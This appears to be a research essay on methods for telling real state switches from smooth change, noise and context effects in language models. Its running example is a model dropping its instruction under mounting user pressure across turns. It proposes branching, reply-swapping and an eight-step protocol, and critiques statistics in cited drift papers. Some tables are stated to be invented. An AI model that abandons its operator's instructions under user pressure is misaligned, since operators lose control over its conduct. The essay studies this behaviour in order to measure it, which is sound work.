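Only seven children showed hysteresis, and for three of them the two switching points were a single step apart, a gap that one mistake could produce. A child who notices distance differences of three or more, but makes a mistake the first time the difference is three, appears to switch at four on the way up and below three on the way down. About 50 children gave answers that fitted no pattern, so mistakes were probably common. The control test can't rule this out because it kept the distance constant.

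Studies of neural networks gave conflicting results. *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar, 1996) applied tests based on catastrophe theory to an earlier version of the network and found no stage transitions. It concluded that such networks can't reproduce what children do. The result also showed that the tests don't find stages in every system that learns.

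Schapiro and McClelland confirmed that the original network showed no hysteresis and no jumps in 560 test sessions, although its scores were bimodal. Nothing in the network changed during a test, so it couldn't have shown either. They then added random noise and a feedback mechanism. After each answer, the mechanism adjusted how strongly weight and distance affected the next one, in whichever direction would have made the last answer more definite. This version produced the last column of the table. They conclude that the transition in children is typically continuous, though a few children made larger jumps than the network usually did.

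A language model's answers influence its later answers through the context. Weak feedback of this kind moves a switching point slightly, which looks like a small amount of hysteresis, while strong feedback can create two stable states. The useful measurement is therefore the distance between the two switching points relative to the noise. The design of the network also matters. According to *Modelling cognitive developmental transitions in neural networks*, genuine transitions can occur in networks where activation spreads in all directions.

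In *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015) found that distinct rules best explained the answers of 779 children who took the task on paper. A mixture of rules and graded sensitivity better explained the answers of 808 children who played an online version with a time limit and feedback. Van der Maas himself calls it debatable whether he proved Piaget's theory, because children acquire related skills with long gaps in between.

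### Copying a run and continuing it

An experimenter can save a model's context at any turn and generate a hundred different continuations from it, which is impossible with a child, who can take a test only once in a given state. From these continuations, the experimenter can estimate how likely the run is, at each turn, to end in the later behaviour. The table gives such estimates for four invented runs, where the later behaviour is the model breaking its instruction at turn 40.

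| What the run is really like | From turn 1 | From turn 10 | From turn 22 | From turn 23 | From turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated breaches, 5% chance each turn | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Steady drift | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Gradual commitment through the model's own replies | 50% | 58% | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Lasting switch with a 5% chance each turn, which happened at turn 23 | 71% | 65% | 52% | 80% | 80% |

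Only the last run has a turn that makes a large difference. With 100 continuations from each turn, the rise from 52% to 80% is more than four times its standard error. If the experimenter found the turn by searching for the largest rise, new continuations should be used to confirm it. Steady drift and a switch that comes at turn 23 in every run would both give a flat row, because the outcome is certain from the start, so the experimenter would have to use the scores within each run to tell them apart.

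As a check on these probabilities, the average of the new probability over all the next turns the model might write must equal the present one. If the present probability is 10%, the next turn has at most a one-in-nine chance of raising it to 90%. A run chosen because it ended dramatically will usually show a rising probability, so the rise alone is not evidence of a switch.

The same rule raises a question about a result in *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), which cut a model's answers to exam questions at the 25th or 200th token and generated new endings. Accuracy fell, especially after the later cut, and the paper took this as a sign that the model locks into a path. But if the original answers and the new endings came from the same sampling procedure, average accuracy should not change, because each new ending is another draw from the same distribution. The drop therefore suggests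 that the researchers generated or selected the two differently. Anyone who branches runs should first check that unaltered copies, on average, end as the originals did.

A single word may sometimes cause a large change in probability. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that swapping one token for another likely one can change the outcome of the whole text. For example, "Billy woke up in a" might lead to a story about a summer holiday, and "Billy woke up in the" to science fiction. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) looks for such points by finding where the model gives its chosen token a low probability. Choosing where to branch this way takes little compute, but low confidence doesn't show that the branches will stay different.

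Branching also measures variance better than a moving window over one run. Sampling a hundred replies from the same context shows how much the model's output varies at that turn, and temporary deviations earlier in the run can't inflate the estimate.

### Stopping halfway

The most direct way to distinguish a fast smooth change from a jump is to hold the cause constant partway through the change. Van der Maas notes in the Santa Fe Institute chapter that every intermediate value is stable if the change is smooth. In the cusp model, a ball that has left the lower valley keeps rolling even if the cause, *a*, is held constant.

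Suppose a user pushes a model to drop its instruction, a little harder at every turn, and compliance with the instruction falls from 90% to 20% within three turns. The experimenter can make several copies of the run at the point where compliance is about 55% and continue them without increasing the pressure. If compliance stays near 55%, the change was steep but smooth. If some copies go to 90% and others to 20%, the intermediate level is unstable. Because the context keeps growing, pressure accumulates even when each new message is no stronger than the last. Removing the oldest pressing message whenever a new one arrives keeps the total constant.

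Van der Maas and colleagues ran a similar test on people, who they suspected switch abruptly from careful answers to guessing when they have to answer faster and faster. They rewarded participants for getting close to 75% of answers right, halfway between the accuracy of guessing and that of careful answering. The participants alternated between the two, which suggests that they had no stable way of working at 75% accuracy. An experimenter can likewise instruct a model to stay at an intermediate level and check whether each reply is intermediate or only the average is.

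A more thorough version of the experiment is possible with developer interfaces that accept invented "assistant" turns. The experimenter writes the model's recent replies at ten levels of compliance, from fully compliant to fully non-compliant, starts many runs from each level, and records whether compliance then rises or falls. If there is one stable level, the average change is zero only at that level. If there are two, the average change is also zero at a third level between them, and runs that start near this middle level move away from it in both directions.

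A test for divergence varies b. In an old survey on demobilising soldiers that van der Maas reanalysed, the distribution of opinions had one peak among people with weak feelings and two among people with strong feelings. For an AI model, b might be the number of its own earlier replies that remain in the context. If feedback from these replies creates the two states, runs should form one group when the software removes the replies and two groups when it keeps them.

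It is best to look for the two groups in the log-odds rather than the probabilities. If the log-odds across runs form a single bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation above about 1.4, the probabilities will still have two peaks, because the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probabilities crowds them towards 0 and 1.

### Hysteresis when the past stays in the text

To test for hysteresis, the experimenter raises the cause step by step, lowers it again, and compares the levels at which the behaviour changes in each direction. With language models, this test can give a false positive. Suppose a user's pressure rises from 0 to 10, one step per turn, and then falls back to 0 at the same rate, and that the model shows some behaviour whenever the average pressure of all the messages in its context is at least 4. On the way up, the behaviour appears at a pressure of 8. On the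 way down, it never disappears, because the average is still about 4.8 when the pressure returns to 0. The model is still responding to the old messages, and the behaviour stops after five more messages without pressure. The test would therefore appear to show extreme hysteresis even though the model has no second stable state.

The simplest check is therefore to wait longer at the end, although a model that adds up evidence instead of averaging it would not return to its earlier behavior no matter how long the wait.

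Deleting all the earlier text cannot show whether a change of regime is real, because any model will return to its starting behaviour when its context is reset. Replacing the user's messages and the model's replies separately is a more informative test. The percentages below are invented and show how often the behaviour occurs once the pressure has stopped.

| Context | The model's replies sustain it | The user's messages sustain it |
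|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 90% | 90% |
| Neutral messages in place of the user's pressure | 85% | 15% |
| Earlier-style replies in place of the model's late ones | 15% | 85% |
| Both replaced | 5% | 5% |

The first column describes the closest a model with fixed weights can come to true hysteresis, because the behaviour keeps itself going after its original cause is gone.

Some evidence suggests that a model's own replies can have this effect. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that a model's final answer in a conversation usually resembles its previous one closely, regardless of the earlier conversation's quality. But in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), where 19 models received their own first output as context for a second turn, the rate at which decisions flipped ranged from 1% to 85% across models. An experiment that sweeps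 the cause therefore needs a baseline for the particular model it tests.

The effect of removing text may also depend on where the text was. A persona in the system-level instructions usually occurs together with traces of that persona in the conversation. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) removes the persona from the instructions in its experiments but leaves the traces. If an operator deletes an instruction and the behaviour continues, these traces are an obvious possible cause.

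Instead of deleting the earlier text, an experimenter can leave it in place and add text that pushes the other way. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) did this with personality instructions in models that process both images and text. The second instruction generally overrode the first, but its effect was weaker than when it was given alone. For example, an instruction to be low in openness lowered the score on a questionnaire scale to 1.0 by itself, but only to 2.3 when it followed a different personality. The earlier text clearly still affected the model, but the model was not stuck in the first personality.

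A good way to interpret countering is to present the same messages in both orders, for example ten that push towards a behaviour followed by ten that push away from it, and then the reverse. If the model adds up the evidence, it ends in the same place both times. If recent messages count more, its final behaviour follows the last ten. If it locks into whichever state it reaches first, its final behaviour follows the first ten. Extra weight on the beginning of the context would also favour the first ten, but that effect would persist if neutral text replaced the model's replies, whereas a lock that depends on those replies would disappear.

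People also use "hysteresis" more loosely. *Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (2025) applies it to one session in which a score was 0.68 before a "collapse" and 0.71 after the recovery. These scores show a difference between two moments, but no cause was raised and then lowered, so there are no switching points to compare.

### Bounded drift and a slope of −1

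*Drift No More?* (Dongre and colleagues, October 2025) combines a weak test with a better one. In one set-up, a model had to rewrite a passage for eight turns as three bullet points in an academic tone, while new instructions increasingly contradicted these rules, for example by asking for a personal anecdote. In the other, it played a customer of a shop or airline. In both set-ups, divergence from the reference model stayed within a limited range.

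The researchers' case for a restoring force rests on the negative slope of their regression, but independent noise gives a slope of −1. To see why, let the divergence be a fixed level m plus an independent error e at each turn:

divergence at turn t = m + eₜ

change = eₜ₊₁ − eₜ

slope = covariance of change and divergence / variance of divergence = −σ²/σ² = −1

The change from turn t to the next turn includes the error at turn t with a minus sign, so a high value tends to be followed by a fall even when nothing pulls it back. In a long series, the slope of the change against the current value is the autocorrelation between successive turns minus 1. The slope is 0 for a random walk and −0.1 for a slow return that leaves 90% of each deviation in place at the next turn. A slope of −1 could come from independent errors alone or from a model that corrects itself completely within one turn.

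| Model | Reminders | Slope | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Noise would also make the regression explain half of the variation in the changes. For GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B without reminders, it explained 49.4%.

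The regressions seem to rest on very little data. The published rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, which is what seven data points give, so each regression probably used the seven changes in a single eight-turn series. In series this short, even a random walk often gives a slope of −0.5 or lower. The slope of −2.44 would mean that each deviation reverses and grows by 44% at every turn, so there would be no stable equilibrium. A straight line also crosses zero only once, so even if runs settled at two different levels, this method would give one equilibrium, possibly at the unstable point between them.

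The reminders are better evidence, because the researchers decided when to intervene and had runs without reminders for comparison. In the customer simulations, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence and raised a model judge's ratings by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. The averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they probably understate the effect. The estimated equilibria are less consistent. The estimate for Llama 70B rose, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift.

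An operator can lower the divergence with a reminder, but this doesn't show that anything pulls the divergence back to a fixed level, because the reminder stays in the context and permanently changes the conditions. To test for such a restoring force, the experimenter could delete the reminder after one turn, keep the improved reply, and see whether divergence climbs back to its old level over the following turns. Divergence did rise again after a reminder in some of the runs, but this is hard to interpret because the reminder was still present.

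The same kind of push would show whether the regions Ko and Geiping found are attractors. An experimenter could replace the last two replies with ones typical of another model and then let the original model continue. An attractor can also be a cycle. Ko and Geiping cite work in which repeated paraphrasing settled into alternating between two versions of a text. In that case, the experimenter should compare odd turns with odd turns and even turns with even turns.

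### A protocol, with the cheapest tests first

Each step below rules out one rival explanation. A claim that fails a step may still hold in a weaker form. For example, a change that fails step 5 can be sharp enough to matter to users without being a switch between two states.

1. Read a continuous score at every turn of individual runs, using copies so that the questions don't enter the conversation. If the break disappears, the rival is a threshold in the scoring or an average over runs.
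2. Repeat the runs with the same user messages, the same software and no change in difficulty. Then move any message that comes just before the break. If the break moves with the message, its cause is outside the model.
3. Compare each run with smooth curves and with surrogate data that have the same autocorrelation. This removes drift and wandering noise as explanations.
4. Continue the run many times from just before and just after the break. If the later behaviour is no more likely after it than before, the rival is an isolated event.
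5. Hold the cause constant when the score is halfway. A score that stays there points to fast smooth change.
6. Push the run out of its new behaviour, remove the push and wait. If the run doesn't come back, it may have been on a random walk, or the new behaviour may be too unstable to count as an attractor.
7. Raise the cause and lower it again, replacing the user's messages and the model's replies separately. This tests whether the behaviour sustains itself or old evidence in the context keeps it going.
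8. Predict where the break will come under conditions nobody has tried, and then run them. If a model changes at turn 23 under mild pressure, the theory should say at which turn it will change when the pressure doubles. The rival here is a description that fits only the runs it came from.
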